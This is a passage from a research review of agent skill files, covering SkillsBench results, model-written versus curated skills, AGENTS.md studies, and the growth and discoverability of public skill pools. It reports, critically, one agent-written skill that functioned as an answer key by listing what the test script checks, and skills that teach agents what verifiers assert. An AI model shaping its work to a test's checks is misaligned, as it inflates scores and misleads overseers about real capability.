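The clearest success for a self-generated skill was also suspect. On a task about web pages whose contents jump around as they load, Claude Code passed every run with its own skill and none with the curated one. But the agent that wrote the skill had worked inside the test environment. The skill named the exact components at fault and listed every label the test script would check, so it was closer to an answer key than a reusable procedure.

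The experiment therefore shows that a skill that a model writes before starting a task is a poor substitute for a curated one, but it doesn't show why. Even a cleaner version would test only what the model can write down before trying the task, and an agent can learn a good deal by trying. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, agents rewrote skills after a practice attempt, and this helped all three models on Terminal-Bench.

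### Expert-written and model-written skills

*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), a paper about an agent that creates and manages its own skills, reports a better result for self-generated skills. On 75 SkillsBench tasks and a second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, the agent did better with these skills than with none, but again worse than with human-written ones. Part of that gap came from tasks for which the agent failed to produce a usable skill.

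A skill written by one model can help another. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for tasks in AppWorld's simulated apps. The skills in each pair had the same intended purpose, but one contained useful content and the other harmful content. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 tasks without skills, 40% with the useful skills and 20% with the harmful ones. The paper has no estimate of uncertainty, and 30 tasks is a small sample, but the 17-point gain is similar to what curated skills add on SkillsBench. A skill's benefit may depend on whether the model using it already had the knowledge, not on whether a human wrote it.

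Models can also lose useful content when they edit a skill. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compared versions of the same curated material on 40 tasks, with three runs of each. A small model passed 26.7% of its runs without a skill, 42.5% with the original, and 29.2% with a language model's structured rewrite. A plain-text rewrite kept more of the gain (37.5%), and a version shortened by an ordinary program kept all of it (44.2%). A larger model also did worse with the structured rewrite (55.8%) than with the original (64.2%). The margins of error overlap, but the pattern suggests that some of the value is in details or wording that a rewrite can lose.

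Expert-written skills are getting harder to identify. Skills in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library for research agents, usually start as a language model's draft. The developers then review the text, test the workflow where they can, and revise the skill as they learn when it fails. Some of the gain that a comparison credits to human expertise may come from this checking.

### What the most helpful skills contained

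Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills on the ten SkillsBench tasks that improved most, to see what good skills contribute. They link eight of these tasks to a particular kind of content.

| Task | Without skills | With skills | What the skills supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching requests to a language model | 1.9% | 94.4% | A script with calibrated default settings |
| Detecting network intrusions | 0% | 81.5% | The right data source and its quirks |
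| Analysing hedge funds' filings | 0% | 68.5% | A script with calibrated default settings |
| Identifying flood risk | 1.9% | 68.5% | The right data source and its quirks |
| Analysing protein levels | 11.1% | 77.8% | A condition that a correct answer must meet |
| Locating earthquakes relative to plate boundaries | 3.7% | 68.5% | A condition that a correct answer must meet |
| Reading the structure of a 3D scene | 0% | 59.3% | The exact file format required |
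| Scheduling factory jobs | 0% | 55.6% | A condition that a correct answer must meet |

A calibrated default is a setting already known to work. A model without the skill can write a similar script but has to find good settings by trial and error, so the skill mainly saves work. The hedge-fund skill also explained where the US securities regulator publishes its filings, how they are laid out and how to compare one quarter with the next. This information is public, but the agents without the skill either failed to find the right filings or misread the tables.

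The skill for factory scheduling is closer to a reminder than a source of new knowledge. Agents without it produced schedules that ignored machine maintenance periods. The skill explained how to include such limits and how to set up OR-Tools, a public library for scheduling problems. The models probably knew that a schedule must respect maintenance periods, and may well have known the library too.

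The same question arises for the flood task. Agents without skills used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution to the river data. The skill specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which the US Geological Survey uses to estimate how often a river will reach a given level, and the exact functions to call. A strong model has probably seen this standard method. Li and colleagues did not test a one-line prompt naming the method, which would have shown how much of the 66.7-point gain came from the reminder and how much from the detailed steps.

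Most of the content in these eight skills was therefore public knowledge that the agents did not find or use. That content still matters, because an agent that never finds the right filing fails even if the filing is public. But a large gain from a skill is weak evidence that the model lacked the underlying knowledge. The benchmark can also make knowledge seem scarcer than it is, because its format allows tasks without internet access, where an agent can't look anything up.

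Two of the patterns can raise a benchmark score without improving the work, because the agent learns what the test checks. The audit describes the file format as one "the verifier inspects" and the conditions as ones "the verifier asserts", where the verifier is the test script. Li and colleagues advise skill authors to include such details when an agent can't infer them, and real tasks have similar requirements, such as the manager's initials in column H.

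### Did the skills contain the answers?

Liu and colleagues argue that SkillsBench's skills are too closely tailored to its tasks. In their main example, the agent must identify the days on which rivers flooded at US monitoring stations. The task comes with three skills. One explains how to download water levels from the Geological Survey, another gives the exact web address of the official flood thresholds, and the third contains code for counting flood days. Liu and colleagues write that together the skills "almost directly spell out the exact solution guide".

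Li and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They required each skill to apply to a whole class of problems, and its author to write it independently of the benchmark, from public repositories or earlier experience. The automated checks for file names and expected outputs also look for the exact commands that solve a task, and human reviewers consider whether each skill would be useful outside the benchmark.

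Both accounts can be true, because the checks can keep the answer out of a skill while leaving in every step needed to reach it. Skills for downloading river data and for finding flood thresholds each apply to many tasks, but a set of exactly the three skills that one task needs is a guide to that task. Contributors submit a task and its skills together, so they can choose general skills that fit the task perfectly. The audit of the most helpful skills also recommends descriptions specific enough for the agent to recognize at first glance.

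The criticism is weaker as an explanation of the average gain. Liu and colleagues work through only one example and don't measure how many tasks have the same problem. Claude's gain did shrink to three points when they removed the curated skills from the pool, but that could be because the curated skills were tailored to the tasks or because most public skills are of lower quality. Even if the ten most helpful sets of skills were all answer keys and those tasks were excluded, the other 77 tasks would still show an average gain of about 10 points, although some of their skills may be closely tailored too.

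Whether tailoring is a flaw depends on the use. An employee who enters receipts every month wants a skill that spells out the whole job, so SkillsBench may be a fair guide to skills that people write for their own recurring work. It is a fair guide to public skills only when someone else has already published instructions for nearly the same job.

### Replacing the skill with irrelevant text

Li and colleagues did not test whether irrelevant text of the same length would also change the scores. That control would separate the effect of a skill's content from the effect of having more text in the context.

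Skill descriptions may affect an agent's answer even if it never opens the skills. *The Regression Tax* (2026) describes a question about average US customs duties that Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered as 37.7% without skills. With any of three skill libraries installed, it answered 38.757%, although it never opened a skill and had only the names and descriptions in its context. This is a single case, but it shows why measuring harm requires a control, just as measuring benefit does.

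*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models without skills, with three skills found by keyword search, and, as a control, with three irrelevant skills of the same length. One model attempted about 2,000 programming and data-processing problems, and the other three attempted only about 500. In two further tests, each model received the one skill it needed.

| Model | Ordinary tasks, no skill | Ordinary tasks, skills from search | Ordinary tasks, irrelevant skills | Invented rules, right skill | Research details, right skill |
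|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 99% | 61% |

On ordinary tasks, the skills found by search did no better than irrelevant text, and both lowered Claude Haiku's score by three or four points. Sha and colleagues conclude that the models already knew enough to solve these tasks, so more text could only distract them. But the comparison covers only areas where a model could solve at least one task without help, so it leaves out those where skills might have helped most. SkillsBench has the opposite bias, because it rejected tasks on which skills made no difference.

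The other two tests involved knowledge that the models lacked. For one, the researchers invented arbitrary rules, such as a custom checksum, and described each rule only in its own skill. Models without the right skill had no way to know the rule, so they all scored 0%. With the right skill, scores ranged from 72% to 100%. The other test used 18 skills that the researchers' software had generated from scientific papers. The models had to report details such as the exact dose of a chemical in a particular study. They again scored 0% without skills or with irrelevant text, but 61% to 78% with the right skill.

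These results are strong evidence that a skill can give a model information it lacks, and that the gain doesn't come from the extra length. The research details add to the evidence from private and recent facts because they come from published papers. Some of those papers may have been in the models' training data, but the models couldn't recall the figures. Public skills could therefore supply missing facts even when they only repeat published information.

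However, looking up a dose in a supplied document is much easier than doing expert work. Sha and colleagues describe these as narrow recall tests, and the models answered in one attempt instead of working as agents with tools. The experiment can't show how much of SkillsBench's 16.6-point gain would remain under the same control.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) applied a similar control to skills that a model had written for broad families of data-science tasks. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the skills did not significantly improve on having no skill, and text of the same length performed about as well. The skills probably contained little that the models didn't already know. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) varied parts of skills for logic and maths problems. Rewording a skill or changing its name made little difference, but replacing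 its instructions while keeping its name eliminated the largest gains. When skills do help, the gains seem to come from their instructions.

### Instruction files for code repositories

Before the skill format, many programmers already put advice for any agent working on their code in a file called AGENTS.md in the project's main folder. Unlike a skill, this file enters the context in full at the start. More than 60,000 public repositories have such a file, and some harnesses can write one automatically.

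*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. It used 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written their own files, plus 300 software bugs from SWE-bench. Four agents attempted the tasks without a file and with a model-written one. On the 138 new tasks, the agents were also tested with the developers' files.

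The model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. However, the developers' files did better than the model-written ones, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. Both kinds of file also increased costs, the model-written ones by 20% or more on average.

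The agents acted on the advice. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. But most model-written files described the project's layout, and agents with such a file took about as many steps to reach the code they needed as agents without one. A model writes the file by reading the repository, which the agent can do for itself. Developers can add facts that aren't in the repository, which may be why their files did better.

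The tests also check only whether the new code works, so they can miss other effects of a file, such as getting the agent to follow the project's conventions. A file that made every agent use the right package tool wouldn't raise the score if the code passed either way. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers limit these files to instructions that agents need and can't find elsewhere. In Anthropic's terms, many of those instructions would be preferences.

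*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) is a smaller study, with 17 tasks for Codex and 15 for Claude. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists both studies as null or conflicting results. Both studies used projects in Python, a language models handle well, so the files could add less knowledge than they might for a rarer language.

### Know-how that a file cannot hold

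Experts may do a job well without being able to write down everything it involves, even if they want to share it. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), a study of how office workers turn their expertise into skills, draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. The study also stresses that knowledge is easier to reuse when the writer and the reader share a working context, as colleagues do. Strangers who exchange skills through a public registry usually lack that shared context.

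Some of what people call tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. *PRAXIS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes a task that depended on an agreement between two parts of a program. The agreement appeared nowhere in the request or the code. The agent submitted a tidy solution that failed every test, and had no sign that it was missing anything. A developer who knew about the agreement could explain it in one sentence of a skill. The agent would still have to open the skill, though, and it is less likely to do that when it doesn't know that it needs help.

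Other know-how is hard to write down because it depends on judgment. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), an essay on agents in social science, argues that searching the literature breaks down into explicit steps, while coming up with a theory mostly doesn't. Researchers also rely on a sense of timing, whom to trust and which questions in a field are still open. The essay quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "we can know more than we can tell". A skill could list a journal's submission requirements, but it would be hard to write one that conveys what the editors find interesting.

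For some activities, the rules change as people follow them. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses an example from the sociologists Harry Collins and Martin Kusch: writing a genuine love letter. A social group keeps revising what counts as genuine, so no fixed procedure can capture it, and people have to stay involved with the group to keep up. Similarly, according to the paper, spelling out the meaning of humor or music can destroy it.

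A model may have learned some judgment about writing and research from the many good examples in its training data, and a skill could remind the model to use it. But a file is a poor way to supply judgment that the model lacks, and an expert would do better to review the model's work than to write a skill.

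## Does capability rise as the number of public skills grows?

People have published millions of skill files, although some know-how doesn't fit in a file. If each new file helped agents do slightly more, a released model would become more capable every week with no change to its weights or scaffold. Whether this happens depends on how many files contain something new and whether agents find the ones they need.

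### Counts of the public pool

Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 skills in January 2026, while building SkillsBench, and 2,014,000 in April. The April count is 54 times the January one, but the pool probably didn't grow that much. The January count probably covered fewer sources, since it is close to what one marketplace alone listed a few weeks later. The April count combines 1,773,213 skills from marketplaces, 234,896 from GitHub and 5,891 from partners, and Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each group but not between groups. Skills listed both on GitHub and in a marketplace were therefore counted twice, and there may be many of these because marketplace entries often point to files on GitHub. Li and colleagues could download only 767,430 of the skills, about 38% of the April total. The other entries led to deleted or private repositories, had no files to copy, or failed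 to download.

The April snapshot shows a peak of 33,692 new skills on April 7, but the dates are unreliable because they record when somebody last changed the repository, which can be long after the skill first appeared. If a developer wrote ten skills in November and edited the repository on April 7, all ten would look new on April 7. This moves skills towards the end of the period and probably makes the rise look steeper than it was.

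Growth is easier to follow on a single registry. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, tracked skills.sh as it grew from 2,179 listings on January 16 to 40,285 on February 5. Nearly a quarter of the new listings arrived on January 25, just as the OpenClaw agent was going viral. Ling and colleagues suspect that the same wave of public attention drove both. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, followed ClawHub, OpenClaw's own registry, for longer. It grew from 33,399 skills on March 20 to 65,175 on June 22 and 68,096 on July 14. Its net growth slowed from around 340 skills a day in the first period to around 130 a day in the second.

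Other counts try to cover all public skills. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) put the total at more than 280,000 in late February. The largest count is from July, when *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public GitHub repositories, over ten times GitHub's own estimate of about 349,000 files. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so Destefanis and colleagues divided the search by file size until every range had fewer than 1,000 results. The count is still a lower bound, because the search leaves out private repositories, inactive ones and most forks (copies of a whole repository). A crawl in the same month for *@skills* (2026) found 56,804 skills in 1,133 repositories, 67 times fewer.

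| Date in 2026 | Source | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 16 | Ling and colleagues | skills.sh | 2,179 |
| January | Li and colleagues | First SkillsBench snapshot | about 37,000 |
| February 5 | Ling and colleagues | skills.sh | 40,285 |
| Late February | Li, Mu and colleagues | All public skills | over 280,000 |
| March 20 | Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub | 33,399 |
| April | Li and colleagues | Marketplaces, GitHub and partners, added together | 2,014,000 |
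| June 22 | Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub | 65,175 |
| July 14 | Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub | 68,096 |
| July | *@skills* | 1,133 GitHub repositories | 56,804 |
| July | Destefanis and colleagues | SKILL.md files on public GitHub | 3,797,117 |
| July | Destefanis and colleagues | The same files, counting identical ones once | 1,877,981 |

The pool of public skills has clearly grown a great deal, but a growth rate calculated from two rows with different sources would mostly reflect the difference in method.

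### Copies and near-copies

Many public skill files are copies. Wang and colleagues started SkillCorpus with about 821,000 files and ended with 96,401 skills. They first removed about 537,000 files by choosing among sources, merging duplicate repositories and discarding broken or badly formed files. Of the 283,844 files left, 169,465 (59.7%) were exact copies. They then removed another 13,268 near-copies by comparing the remaining skills by meaning, and fewer than 5,000 skills through safety and licence checks.

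Destefanis and colleagues found that 50.5% of skill files across GitHub as a whole were byte-for-byte copies of another file. A copy with one changed word counts as distinct under that test, so the share is higher if near-copies are included. Skills have no package manager to install them from a central source, so developers often reuse a skill by copying its folder into their own project. A count of files therefore reflects both how many skills people have written and how widely they use them.

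Ling and colleagues found that 46.3% of the skills on skills.sh shared a name with at least one other, ignoring capital letters and special characters. Some names appeared more than 100 times. Shared names are a rough measure of repetition, since skills with the same name can give quite different advice and skills with different names can give the same advice. Repetition can also be useful if a later version is better than the original. But Ling and colleagues warn that copies that differ only in wording add listings without adding new capabilities.

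*Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that only 722 of about 11,500 software engineering skills (6.3%) overlapped across four marketplaces, so most copying may happen within sources, particularly on GitHub. Bulk publishing also adds to the number of public skills. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) traced 17,284 of about 138,000 skill files to a single contributor.

In July, GitHub had nearly 1.9 million skill files, not counting exact copies. The number of different tasks they cover matters more for capability, but it is unknown.

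### A formula for the uplift from a pool

Suppose an agent gets a task and can search the whole pool. The pool helps only if somebody has published a skill that fits the task and the agent finds it and opens it. Skills that don't fit can waste the agent's effort or mislead it. A simple formula combines these effects:

expected uplift = coverage × discovery × gain − harm

- Coverage is the chance that the pool holds a skill that fits the task.
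- Discovery is the chance that the agent finds and loads a fitting skill if the pool has one.
- Gain is the rise in the pass rate when the agent uses a fitting skill.
- Harm is the average loss from unsuitable skills, over all tasks.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Illustrative case | Coverage | Discovery | Gain | Harm | Expected uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
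| Original pool | 30% | 50% | 20 pp | 1.0 pp | 2.0 pp |
| Pool twice as large, same search | 36% | 40% | 20 pp | 1.2 pp | 1.7 pp |
| Pool twice as large, better search | 36% | 50% | 20 pp | 1.0 pp | 2.6 pp |

In the original pool, 30% coverage × 50% discovery × 20 points gives a gain of 3 points, or 2 after subtracting 1 point of harm. Doubling the pool raises coverage only to 36% in this example, because many new files are copies or deal with jobs that older skills already cover. The extra skills also make the right one harder to find, so discovery falls from 50% to 40% and the larger pool does slightly worse than the original. Discovery would have to stay above about 42% for the larger pool to help, before counting any extra harm. If a better search system kept discovery at 50%, the new skills would add 0.6 points.

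The formula leaves some things out. A larger pool might contain a better skill for a job that the smaller pool already covered, which would raise the gain but not coverage. Discovery and gain are also related, because an agent may ignore a skill mostly when it doesn't need one.

The search experiment by Liu and colleagues allows a rough check of the formula. In the setting where the pool included the suitable skills, coverage was 100%. The search put 65.5% of those skills among its first five results, and Claude Opus 4.6 opened at least one skill in 44% of its runs, which gives a discovery rate of about 29%. Multiplying that by the 20-point gain from fully loaded skills predicts an uplift of 5.8 points, compared with a measured 4.7. The difference could come from harm, chance or the crude estimate of discovery. The formula is less accurate where the suitable skills were already in the folder.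 Claude opened a skill in only 62% of those runs but kept 79% of the gain, probably because it skipped skills mainly on tasks where they mattered less.

### Finding one skill among many

The share of suitable skills found rose only from 65.5% in the first five results to 68.3% in the first ten, so nearly a third were missing even from the longer list. Keyword search found 26.6% in its first five results, while search by meaning found 63.1%, probably because people describing a task don't use the same words as the skill's author.

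The agent also has less information than a search engine, because it normally sees only names and descriptions. Searching the full text as well added two points in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. *SkillRouter* (2026) studied 75 queries against a pool of about 80,000 skills and, according to *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found that the full text often contains the information needed to identify the right skill.

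In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested how skill discovery changes with the size of the pool. They kept 82 SkillsBench tasks and their suitable skills fixed and added between 10 and 10,000 irrelevant skills from a marketplace. They ran GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 three times on each task. A task counted as solved if at least one of the three runs passed, so the scores are higher than single-run pass rates.

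The study compared two ways of choosing skills. In the ordinary way, the agent sees every skill's name and description and decides which to open as it works. In the other, called hybrid preselection, a language model first writes several search queries, looks through the results and passes at most five skills to the agent. The table gives averages over the three models, which solved 29.2% of the tasks on average without skills.

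| Irrelevant skills added | Suitable skills opened, agent chooses | Tasks solved, agent chooses | Tasks solved, hybrid preselection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 38.6% | 52.8% |
| 10,000 | not tested | not tested | 50.4% |

When the agent chose for itself, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills reduced the benefit of skills from 22.4 points to 9.4. All three models did worse. The share of runs in which the agents opened no skills rose from 9.3% to 51.6%, but when they did open one, it was usually suitable. *Skill-Use* (2026) found the same pattern with far smaller libraries. Once its agents had ten or more skills, nearly all the loss came from runs in which they called none, and wrong choices stayed at a few percent.

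The models could still recognise most of the suitable skills when Liu, Chen and Zhang asked them to choose from the full list of names and descriptions without doing the task. With 1,000 skills added, they picked 73.9% of the suitable ones. The content of the list seems to matter more than its length. On ten tasks, the researchers replaced the text describing irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length, and the share of suitable skills that agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%.

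With preselection, success hardly changed even after the team added 10,000 skills. The small differences in the last column of the table could be chance, but they rule out a collapse like the one in the column beside it. Preselection is part of the scaffold, so how much a larger pool harms an agent's performance depends heavily on the program around the model. A larger pool can also make a strong model much less likely to open suitable skills while barely lowering its success. On a smaller set of 37 tasks, 1,000 extra skills cut the share of suitable skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, a difference of one task.

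The large libraries in this experiment consist of already installed skills. When a user picks five skills by hand, new entries on ClawHub don't make those five harder to find. The size of the public pool affects discovery only when the agent searches that pool or a harness lists a large share of it.

### Pools of 200, 1,000 and 200,000 skills

Li, Mu and colleagues compared pools of 200, 1,000 and 200,000 skills on 30 tasks that ask for finished products such as slides, web pages and short videos. The smallest pool included the best skill they knew of for each task, and they built the larger pools by adding the most-installed marketplace skills.

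A language model compared the outputs of different set-ups in pairs. These comparisons gave each set-up a score, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best at each pool size. Claude Code with access to the whole pool scored 24.3 with 200 skills, 48.1 with 1,000 and 17.2 with 200,000. Claude Code without skills came last at all three sizes. The set-up that came first each time sorted skills into a tree of categories and planned the order in which to use them.

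The researchers rescaled these scores separately for each pool size, so the scores don't show whether Claude Code did worse with 200,000 skills than with 1,000. The drop to 17.2 could mean that Claude Code's work got worse or that the best method's work got better. In the raw results, Claude Code with the whole pool won 34 of its 120 comparisons at the smallest size, 48 at the middle size and 35 at the largest, which is no clear trend. Li, Mu and colleagues think that the harness shows the agent a smaller fraction of the skills as the pool grows, so the agent doesn't see the extra ones. For the largest pool, their own method kept only the 10,000 most-installed skills in its tree and searched the others separately.

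### Coverage and harm

Both experiments started with a suitable skill in the pool for every task, so coverage was 100% at every size and extra skills could add little. This made the experiments much better suited to finding harm from growth than benefit. There is little evidence on coverage itself. SkillCorpus gains were largest when the best skill found by the search closely matched the task, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a bigger pool produces more close matches. Their filtered corpus produced a higher pass rate than the unfiltered collection, which had more than eight times as many files. This was a single run, but it suggests that removing poor skills and copies can help more than adding files.

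Harm is easier to see. When the pool held no suitable skills, two weaker models did slightly worse than they did without skills, though only by a few runs. In *SkillsVote*, the same pool raised two models' scores but lowered a strong model's. Liu, Yang and colleagues built a fixed library of 10,000 public skills, selected for quality, and had a separate agent recommend a few before each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. GPT-5.2 gained 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 mini gained 4.0, but GPT-5.5 fell from 79.8% to 78.1%. On the 30 hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 10 points. That loss is harder to dismiss as chance because each task was run five times, although 30 tasks is still a small set.

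A larger library can also increase token use. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, the agents tested by Liu, Chen and Zhang read about 1.95 million tokens per run, four times as many as before, because the harness kept the long list of skills in the context. Preselecting skills brought token use back to about the original level.

### How scaffolds change over the same months

People keep improving scaffolds as well as adding skills. Xiong and Zhang tracked both the OpenClaw agent's code and its skill registry. The agent's developers made 2,151 commits (saved changes to the code) in December 2025, 16,832 in May 2026, and 7,124 in June. The number of new skill listings peaked earlier, in March, and had fallen to a fraction of that peak by May.

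Neither commit counts nor listing counts measure capability, because a commit might fix a typo or rewrite the agent's memory, and a new listing might be a copy. METR's year of scaffold work, described earlier, raised GPT-4's pass rate by eight points, but no comparable figure exists for a year of additions to public skills.

An improvement to a scaffold can affect every task that a user runs after updating, while a new skill affects only the tasks it fits, and only if the agent finds and opens it. But a skill can help users of many different agents, while an OpenClaw commit helps only OpenClaw users unless somebody builds the same feature elsewhere.

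Maintaining existing skills may matter as much as adding new ones. *How Agent Skills Evolve* collected 84,200 skills from GitHub, keeping only those with more than three commits, and found that most received little maintenance after creation. Frequent changes were concentrated in a small group of complex skills tied to particular software projects. If a library changes its commands and nobody updates the skill, a skill that used to help may start to mislead. In the formula, that skill moves from coverage to harm while the total number of skills stays the same.

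Better scaffolds can also increase the gains from skills that are already public. In the experiment with 1,000 irrelevant skills, preselection raised success by 14 points without any change to the pool. If an agent did better with public skills in October than in April, the cause could be new skills, a better way of finding old ones, or both.

### Testing one fixed model over time

None of the experiments described here tests one fixed model with the public skills available on successive dates. Wang and colleagues say they don't study change over time and describe their corpus as a snapshot from the second quarter of 2026.

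Combining existing studies doesn't show whether capability rises with the number of public skills. Opus 4.7 gained more from the 96,401 skills in SkillCorpus than Opus 4.6 did from a pool of 34,198, but the studies differed in much more than pool size.

A proper series of tests would keep the same weights, tasks, harness and search system and change only the pool of skills. An open-weight model would be the safest choice, because a company can withdraw a model that it hosts. *GitSkills* records when the SKILL.md file first appeared for 458,548 skills, and *How Agent Skills Evolve* recovered older versions of skills from their commit histories. Researchers wouldn't have to wait years for results, because they could use such records to rebuild the pool of, say, November 2025, February 2026 and July 2026, and test the model with each.

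Rebuilding the past this way leaves out skills that people have since deleted. About 2,400 of the 33,399 skills on ClawHub in March were gone by June. If authors or moderators tend to remove bad skills, an old pool rebuilt from the remaining skills would look better than it was. Full copies saved at the time would avoid this problem.

Benchmark leakage is a larger risk. Once a benchmark and its skills are public, anyone can copy those skills into a registry, and later pools would then contain step-by-step help for the test tasks. Scores would rise even if the pool had become no more useful for other work. Testers could prevent this by using tasks that were written after the last snapshot or kept private.

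The test would also need many runs. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 252 runs gave a margin of error of about six points either way, twice the gain they measured when the skills were not hand-picked. Halving that margin would take about 1,000 runs for each date. Running the model without skills at every date would show whether anything else in the test had changed.

A second arm of the experiment could also update the harness to the version available on each date. If the score rose with new skills and an unchanged harness, the growing pool would be adding capability at the rate given by the slope. If it rose only when the harness changed too, better scaffolds would account for the rise, perhaps by making better use of old skills. If it stayed flat in both arms, the first snapshot already contained most of the help these tasks could get from public skills. Testers should also report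 each domain separately, because new skills for a few specialised tasks could raise those scores sharply while barely changing the average.

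## What difference do many authors and narrow domains make?

Anyone who can write clear instructions can publish a skill, and a skill usually covers one narrow kind of task. A new skill can therefore greatly improve results in one field while barely changing the average across all tasks. The gains from public skills depend on whether their authors work in fields where agents need help, and on how many of the skills are good enough to use.

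### The argument from many authors

To improve a scaffold, a programmer has to change the agent's control loop, run the agent on enough tasks to see whether the change helped, and try again. AI companies have more reason to do this for popular uses such as coding than for hydrology. A hydrologist who can't program could still write down which statistical distribution to fit to river data, where to find the official flood thresholds and which mistakes to avoid. So skills may bring effort to fields where no AI company has a team.

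The argument only works if the authors are spread across fields. Suppose people use a model equally often for fifty kinds of work, and a good skill raises the pass rate on one kind by 60 points. That raises the average pass rate by 1.2 points. If fifty specialists each write a good skill for a different kind of work, the average rises by 60 points, but if all fifty write for the same kind, it rises by only about 1.2.

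SkillsBench partly supports the argument. Li and colleagues built a community of about 1,400 people and recruited more than 200 task authors after interviews. The skills in the accepted tasks raised pass rates in all eight domains. But the maintainers rejected 78% of submissions, and nobody reviews the skills on GitHub this way.

### Cheap enhancements before skills

Davidson and colleagues made a similar point in 2023 about post-training enhancements in general. They cited an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which few organisations can afford. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%, which would be about $5,000 for a model like GPT-4. The prompting techniques they reviewed needed no extra training. They concluded that a wide range of people could make leading models more capable, perhaps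 in ways nobody had anticipated.

Many scaffolds are also open source, including OpenHands and OpenClaw, so any programmer can adapt one to a particular field and share the result. Outsiders could therefore make enhancements before skills existed.

The 2023 cost estimates leave out people's time. For one technique, people checked 800,000 reasoning steps in maths solutions, which would take more than 1,100 hours even at five seconds a step. By contrast, a specialist may be able to write a useful skill in an afternoon.

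A single enhancement often helps in one narrow area. Davidson and colleagues also didn't know how broad the gains would be if people combined many enhancements that help with different tasks, and the public pool now makes that question relevant.

### What skills add

Somebody who can write a skill today could have written a long prompt in 2023, at similarly low cost and also without programming. The shared format and the registries mainly make it easier for strangers to reuse the text.

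Skills also move easily between models, whereas fine-tuning improves only the model whose weights it changes. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of skill libraries, Li (2026) classes SKILL.md files as usable across models. Code libraries are only partly portable, because the new model needs access to the same software, and learned add-ons to a model's weights are not portable. In SkillsBench, the same skill folders did raise pass rates for models from eight companies. Anthropic's models may have an advantage because they were trained to know the format, but GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained the most. Portability is an advantage over fine-tuning and specialised code, but not over prompts, which are also portable.

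The clearest difference between a skill and a prompt is that an agent can find a skill by itself, while a user has to know that a prompt exists, find it and paste it in. Skills can therefore bring expert advice to people who don't know they need it. For example, a user who has never heard of the Log-Pearson Type III distribution is unlikely to look for a prompt about it, but an agent with a flood-analysis skill in its folder can still open the skill.

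An agent with a web browser could already find a hydrologist's tutorial. SkillsBench didn't compare skills with web search, so it doesn't show how much more a skill helps.

Finding the right skill gets harder as more authors publish. According to *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide for developers, agents choose skills probabilistically, and no compiler confirms that the right one loaded. According to *@skills*, an agent can reliably choose among fewer than 100 installed skills, so authors compete for its attention by padding their descriptions. A skill from Stripe, the payments company, has about 150 words on when to use it. Such descriptions use about 20 times as many tokens as plain ones, and each added description makes the others harder for the agent to notice. SylphAI, the company behind *@skills*, offers its own way of distributing skills, and it inferred the limit of 100 from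 other research rather than measuring it directly. In the experiment by Liu, Chen and Zhang, performance declined gradually as the number of skills grew.

### Who writes public skills and which ones people install

Evidence about who writes skills is thin and partly contradictory. Anthropic describes most skill authors as experts in their subject, not engineers. But *@skills* argues that authorship remains technical because publishing a skill in effect requires a GitHub repository, even though anyone could write the text.

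Published skills suggest that both are partly right. Of the 26,502 ClawHub skills in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, more than 30% are developer tools, and the next largest category has 12.1%. But product work accounts for 10.1%, design for 9.2% and marketing for 6.2%, so authors also write for people outside programming. The skills also differ by language. English ones centre on technical building blocks such as automation and access to other software, while Chinese ones more often serve a specific use such as video production, social media or finance.

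The number of authors is also unclear. Destefanis and colleagues found skill files in 282,200 GitHub repositories, with about 13 in each. That suggests a large number of publishers, but many of these repositories may contain only copies of other people's skills. The smaller collection in *@skills* averages 50 skills per repository. In another collection, a single contributor published about one skill in eight.

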